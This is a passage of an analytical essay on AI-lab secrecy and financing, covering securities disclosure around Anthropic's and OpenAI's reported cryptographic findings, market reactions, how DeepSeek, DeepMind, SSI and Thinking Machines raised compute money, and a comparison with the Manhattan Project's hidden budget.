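If Anthropic knew of the finding before November 18, when the SEC declared its prospectus effective, section 11 applies. An investor would have to show that a rule required Anthropic to disclose the finding, or that some statement in the prospectus was misleading without it. No disclosure item specifically requires a company to report scientific discoveries. Item 303 might cover a new ability in an unreleased model if managers expected it to affect revenue, but no court has ruled on that.

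The prospectus contained more than 90 pages of risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. If it warned that Anthropic's models might find weaknesses in cryptography in use, when they had already found some, investors could call the warning a half-truth. The question left unresolved in the Facebook case would then be central to their claim.

Investors knew that Claude could do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a significant attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It also said that the findings did not affect any production systems. That remained true of those two findings even if Claude later found flaws in cryptography that people were using, so Anthropic probably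 had no duty to correct the statement. The legal position would have been quite different if the company had repeated it in November as a description of all its work.

Another problem is that buyers in the offering haven't lost money. Anthropic at first expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 and eventually charged $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed at $119.68 on December 3. At that price, the 1.127 billion shares it sold were worth about $41 billion more than buyers had paid, so section 11 damages would be zero. If the undisclosed finding was good news for Anthropic, the company and its earlier shareholders sold too cheaply. So did anyone who sold in late November, when the price was in the $70s. Under Macquarie, those sellers would need a half-truth to sue over, because silence alone isn't enough.

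Nothing in the joint statement suggests that the findings are classified. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and had restricted access themselves. Anthropic therefore probably didn't need a national-security exemption, since the ordinary rule allowed it to withhold the findings.

However, consulting the government doesn't exempt a company from disclosure requirements. No court has decided whether a request from officials to withhold the finding would have protected Anthropic from investor lawsuits if a form had required disclosure. In such a lawsuit, the government could also claim the state secrets privilege, which has ended other cases because courts couldn't hear them without exposing secrets.

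OpenAI, as a private company, owed its investors less. It only had to avoid misleading the people who bought its shares in November.

### Who heard first

The labs told the US government first, which Regulation FD allows. The public learned of the discoveries on December 2 from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other federal bodies. In a joint statement, the three said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in that notice, and Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile it with the joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the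 Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call on the same day. Those three own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic told them about the finding beforehand, Regulation FD could apply, unless they had promised confidentiality or were unlikely to trade on it. What they heard, and on what terms, is not public.

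The labs could restrict what they published, but not how others described it. Cloudflare, a listed company that protects websites, was another of the eight. After a briefing, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the findings a "big deal" on X. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) reports that he suggested, in a post he later deleted, that they were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

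### How markets reacted

Anthropic's shares rose before any official announcement. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that they had reached $107 by November 30, up 36% in five days, amid rumours of a breakthrough in encryption. About 70% of the rise from late November to the December 3 close had happened by then, two days before the government's warning. Some of the rise was a recovery from an earlier fall in AI shares. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic was about to announce work on post-quantum encryption, which turned out to be four papers unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Traders may have correctly believed that Anthropic had found something important without knowing what it was.

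Nasdaq's guidance on rumours covers this kind of trading. Anthropic published the four papers on November 30, but waited until December 5 to confirm that it had also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. It is up to Nasdaq to judge whether that was quick enough, and its exceptions are broad.

The clearest moves came on December 3. The figures for Anthropic and the other listed companies come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), and the Bitcoin figure comes from CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*.

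| Asset | Change on December 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | +17.1% by 12:30 p.m. |
| Palo Alto Networks (computer security) | +16.9% by 12:30 p.m. |
| Anthropic | +7.1% at the close |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency exchange) | −8.5% by 12:30 p.m. |
| Strategy (a company that holds Bitcoin) | −13.9% by 12:30 p.m. |
| Bitcoin | −14% at its lowest, to about $51,000 |

US shares slipped overall that day (Choe, 2026, *Bitcoin drops toward $53,000, and U.S. stocks slip after a warning*), so a general market rise doesn't explain the gains. Investors seem to have bet on companies that could sell better protection and against assets that depend on older protection.

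A foreign codebreaker couldn't have learned from these prices which algorithm was weak. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, but its fall wasn't good evidence that elliptic curves were affected, because most of the people selling it knew no more than the codebreaker did. The joint statement didn't say whether elliptic curves were safe. After it, on December 5, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost that gain by mid-afternoon.

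Sabin reported that cryptocurrencies lost about $200 billion in value within 24 hours that week. Securities law gave their owners no right to an explanation, because a company's disclosure duties protect investors in its own securities, not everyone whose property its discoveries affect. An employee of either lab who used the secret to bet against Bitcoin would face much greater legal risk. US rules against fraud in commodity markets cover trading on stolen confidential information, and in 2024 a California jury found a drug company's employee liable for using his employer's secret to trade another company's shares.

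### What rivals could infer

The warning gave a clue to where the weaknesses are, because the government's remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography. This replaces the methods that computers use to agree on secret keys and sign messages, such as RSA and elliptic curves, but not ciphers like AES. The weaknesses are therefore probably in the methods it replaces, though that still leaves several algorithms and a lot of mathematics to search.

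Rivals also know that two labs found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They could keep their methods secret, but they couldn't warn defenders to replace the old cryptography without telling a foreign lab that it was worth attacking.

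## Raising money while saying little

A lab can legally keep most of its research secret, but it still has to pay for its chips. Some AI developers have found backers who ask few questions, or have hidden the spending inside a larger company's accounts. These arrangements have covered quite large sums, though usually less than a frontier lab now needs.

### DeepSeek and its owner

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that released R1, had no outside investors to inform until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier started High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. High-Flyer had paid for the lab entirely with its own money (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

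Outsiders therefore had only a vague idea of how much compute DeepSeek had. High-Flyer had said it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021. In December 2024 DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A month later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. By contrast, anyone could use Zhipu's prospectus to estimate its research compute to within a factor of about two.

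DeepSeek was much more open about its methods. It published them in detail along with its models, though these are what American labs try hardest to protect. It did conceal the kind of information that those labs' investors tend to reveal.

A hedge fund can't pay for frontier AI for long. High-Flyer reportedly managed about $10 billion. A fund of that size that charges 1% a year plus a fifth of profits would take in about $700 million in a good year with a 30% return, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure every week.

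In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from its founder, Liang. His pitch leaked almost immediately. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, quotes a source who said Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making AI more intelligent. Rivals learned nothing useful from this, since Liang had said much the same in interviews.

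DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described the investors, who included powerful state-backed institutions. The lab announced nothing, but Chinese companies have to register their shareholders. In November Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* listed the investors from the updated records.

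Those records also let an outsider check the size of the deal. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.5 million yuan to 19.9 million, so the new investors' share is

$$\frac{19.9 - 16.5}{19.9} \approx 17\%$$

This is close to the 17.3% that the records give for the partnership holding their shares. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 106 billion, and press reports had put the round at 105.5 billion. The valuation may come from that reported amount, which would make this check partly circular. Readers can also calculate each large backer's contribution. China Mobile, a state-controlled phone company, supplied about 7.7% of the money, or roughly 8 billion yuan.

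A private Delaware company doesn't have to publish its list of shareholders, so nobody can look up OpenAI's. DeepSeek kept its finances private while one man could fund it, but within about four months of first needing outside money, it had told a large part of Chinese industry about its plans.

### Google DeepMind and Alphabet's profits

A lab inside a very profitable company doesn't have to pitch to outside investors. Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind mostly from advertising, and probably spends as much on it as an independent lab spends. At $3 an hour each, renting as many H100s as Epoch AI estimates DeepMind had at the end of 2025 would cost about $42 billion a year, or between $27 billion and $67 billion across Epoch AI's range. Google's real costs are lower because it designs its own chips.

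British company law used to give outsiders a better view of DeepMind's finances. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and the British company kept publishing accounts. The accounts for 2019 showed that it had lost £477 million and that Alphabet had forgiven it a debt of £1.1 billion. The next year DeepMind reported a small profit because other Alphabet companies had provided most of its £826 million in revenue. Alphabet decides what its subsidiaries pay each other, so the profit meant little. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, and the British accounts now cover only part of the combined lab.

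Even Alphabet is approaching the limit of what it can fund from its own cash. Its operations generated about $165 billion in cash in 2025, at least $30 billion less than the capital spending it plans for 2026. Its cash flow is growing quickly, but it has also sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds, including some due in 100 years. Bond buyers care about Alphabet as a whole, so they have little reason to ask what DeepMind costs.

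This is probably the best private arrangement for hiding a lab's compute, but it works for only a few companies, all of which publish their total spending.

### Data centres that someone else owns

Hyperion, the Louisiana site that Meta will rent, will cost about $27 billion. Meta owns only 20% of it, and funds managed by Blue Owl, an American investment firm, own the rest through a joint venture formed in October 2025. A separate company raised most of the money by selling bonds, so the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet.

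Lenders wanted to know what they were lending against. Pimco, a large bond investor, bought about $18 billion of the bonds, and the credit-rating agency S&P rated them A+ and published its reasons. Outsiders learned from the rating, Meta's announcement and press reports of the sale the size of the site (about two gigawatts), the year the lease begins (2029), the length of its first term (four years), and that Meta had promised to cover some of the investors' losses if it left the lease early. Meta's own accounts don't give that much detail about any site it owns outright.

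The vehicle's $27 billion is also only about enough to build the data centre, without the chips. At two gigawatts, it comes to $13.5 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's standard cost for an empty data centre. Filling Meta's would cost about $52 billion more, which would appear in the company's capital spending unless it financed the chips through another vehicle.

xAI did find one. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the lab was raising $20 billion through a company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to it for five years. At Epoch AI's standard cost, that would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt of servers and networking.

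Vehicles like these can raise tens of billions of dollars each. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that private lenders might supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion data centres would need through 2028, so there is room for many more. But a vehicle of this size usually needs either a published rating or a large group of lenders. The public can learn roughly how big the site is from a rating, and someone in a large group of lenders will probably tell a journalist about the deal.

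### Trust in founders

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. The company said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) traces its funding from $1 billion in September 2024 to a total of $7 billion by mid-2026. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI published no research over those two years.

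Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of $10 billion. An investor who heard her pitch told The Information that she wouldn't answer questions about it.

Investors could judge both founders by their records, without learning anything new. Sutskever had helped create OpenAI's GPT models and AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the modern boom in AI. But both labs have since wanted far more compute, and outsiders have learned much more about them.

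On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had invested in SSI after obtaining "rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (NVIDIA, 2026). Neither company disclosed the amount (Dina, 2026), but the press soon reported $5 billion. SSI wrote that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold in 12 months.

A rival could combine those two figures. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on a year of computing at $3 per H100 per hour, it could rent

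$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000{,}000}{3 \times 8{,}760} \approx 190{,}000$$

A total of 190,000 H100s would mean SSI had started with about 19,000, and is still only about a ninth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. SSI has other money, and Nvidia's newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the true figures could be several times higher. Still, before July outsiders had almost no basis for an estimate. The Nvidia deal also showed that SSI was changing hardware, since it had until then mainly used Google's chips, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

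Investors then revealed part of SSI's schedule. In early August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On August 25, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested, posted that he had just been given access to the most important model of the year. He didn't name it, but many readers assumed it was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed rumours that the model could update its own weights while reading a document. The planned release date was better supported than these rumours because it came from an investor.

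Thinking Machines revealed its scale through its supplier NVIDIA, which announced in March 2026 that the lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA's next systems from early 2027. At Epoch AI's standard cost, a gigawatt costs 19 times what Murati had raised in 2025, so somebody else clearly had to pay for most of it.

In July the lab published a model that anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives 41 billion parameters in use at a time and 45 trillion pieces of training data, the two numbers that SpaceX left out for Grok 5. The usual formula puts the initial training at

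$$6 \times 41 \times 10^{9} \times 45 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about half of outside estimates for GPT-4. Rivals did not need a leak to learn that.

The lab's next fundraising leaked in September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported at least $1 billion, then revised the figure to $5–6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. By then, most other outlets had copied the lower figure. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) says the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing the investors in its own funds. So a lab that confides in one venture firm may also be informing dozens of people it has never met. In November the round was apparently still in preparation, and Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reported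 that a third of the team had left.

SSI, a lab without a product, has therefore raised single-digit billions on investors' trust in its founders. It later raised several billion more, but only by showing its research to a company that sells chips to all of SSI's rivals.

### The Manhattan Project's hidden budget

A government can fund a secret programme without investors. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. For the project's first year and a half, the War Department took the money from broad budget lines such as "expediting production" and told nobody in Congress what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, came across some of the project's factories, but left them alone at the request of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson.

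By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide from everyone in Congress. In February, Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the Manhattan Project, and in June he told four senators. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945. About a dozen of the 531 members of Congress had been officially told about the project before the bombing of Hiroshima.

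The table compares this with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate of about $10 billion. It uses consumer prices and a US economy of about $32 trillion in 2026.

| | Whole Manhattan Project | Its peak year | Anthropic, one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars at the time | $1.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $40 billion |
| 2026 dollars | $35 billion | $17 billion | $40 billion |
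| Share of one year's US economy | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.13% |

After inflation, one lab now spends more on compute in a year than the United States spent on the entire Manhattan Project. As a share of the economy, the lab's spending is still only about a third of the project's peak. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta is well above that peak, at an annual rate of about 2.6% of the economy in the third quarter.

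The US government could probably still hide a budget of $40 billion a year from most of Congress, though not easily. That sum would be more than a third of the roughly $106 billion the country spent on all its intelligence agencies in 2024. But the law allows the Pentagon to run some secret programmes while informing as few as eight legislators.

The chips might be fairly easy to hide. If about two-thirds of the $40 billion went on servers and networking, that would be $27 billion a year, or 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Outsiders' estimates of Nvidia's chip sales have been wrong by more than that. Satellites would photograph the building, but it would look much like the commercial data centres being built elsewhere. A secret programme that spent as much as all four companies combined would be impossible to hide this way.

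State money also didn't keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb while most of Congress still knew nothing about the project. The secrecy itself was a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

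### Does a secret lead need state money?

Some people think the United States can't keep a decisive lead in AI while private companies hold it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would have to take charge of the most advanced work by about 2027 or 2028. He expected labs to work with the government much as defence contractors do, with Congress paying for much of the computing hardware and power. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to fund AI as capable as humans, through long-term contracts with leading companies.

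Aschenbrenner worried mainly about theft by spies. The argument from finance is that even a lab with perfect security has to tell investors too much, because only they can supply capital on this scale.

The financing cases support that argument for compute. DeepSeek, SSI and Thinking Machines all began with patient or trusting backers. When these labs needed billions more, outsiders learned much more about their scale, whether or not the labs chose to disclose it. Alphabet has avoided this exposure for DeepMind but not for itself. The cases support the argument less well for methods. Outsiders did not learn how SSI trains its models when it raised its first $7 billion, and Anthropic removed METR's best evidence on Anthropic's research from public view while raising $117.6 billion.

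Those cases fit the opposite view, that investors need to know a lab's spending and revenue but not its methods or unreleased models. Sutskever, who promised to "scale in peace", has acted on this view more consistently than anyone. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that such secrecy could be dangerous, because a lab could keep its best models for internal use and speed up its own research with them while outsiders saw little sign of it.

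The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are further evidence for this view. Both labs were raising money that autumn, but the discovery became public because defenders needed a warning, not because investors asked.

SSI is the hardest case for this view. It had no revenue to show, so its largest investor apparently wanted to see the research. A lab with good sales can show investors those instead, but it makes them by releasing models, which rivals can buy and test. Investors may therefore make secrecy harder to keep simply by wanting a return. Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

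Raising money early lets a lab go longer without revenue. Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its November share sales come to about $249 billion. With no revenue, that would cover the payments to suppliers set out in its prospectus for roughly two and a half years, if it had no other costs. In practice shareholders would revolt long before then, but Anthropic could hold back its best model for some months while selling the others, and it wouldn't have to mention this in its quarterly accounts.

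Critics of a state project also doubt that it would stay hidden. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that China would notice an American Manhattan Project for AI and might sabotage it. They may overstate how recognisable the buildings would be, but a government that gathered most of the country's best researchers in one place would repeat the mistake Flyorov noticed, because those researchers would no longer publish, change jobs or attend conferences.

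On the evidence so far, state funding would mainly help hide how much compute a lab has and when it plans to use it. It would do much less to protect methods, which investors seldom see anyway and which spies stole from the Manhattan Project despite its state funding. A government that needs to hide a very large training run has a good reason to pay for it directly. If the lead depends on an algorithm, nationalising the lab to keep investors from learning it would solve a fairly small problem.

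Both views could be wrong. The case for state funding would look much weaker if a private lab raised, say, $50 billion in a year and outsiders' estimates of its compute later proved wrong by a factor of three or more. It would also look weaker if outsiders could estimate a state-run project's compute as easily as a private lab's.

The case for private secrecy would be weakened most if a rival copied an unpublished method it had learned about through an investor. No such theft is publicly known, but a lab might never discover one, and would have good reason not to announce it if it did. Evidence against the case would be easier to see if large investors started demanding access to research at labs with plenty of revenue, as Nvidia did at a lab with none.
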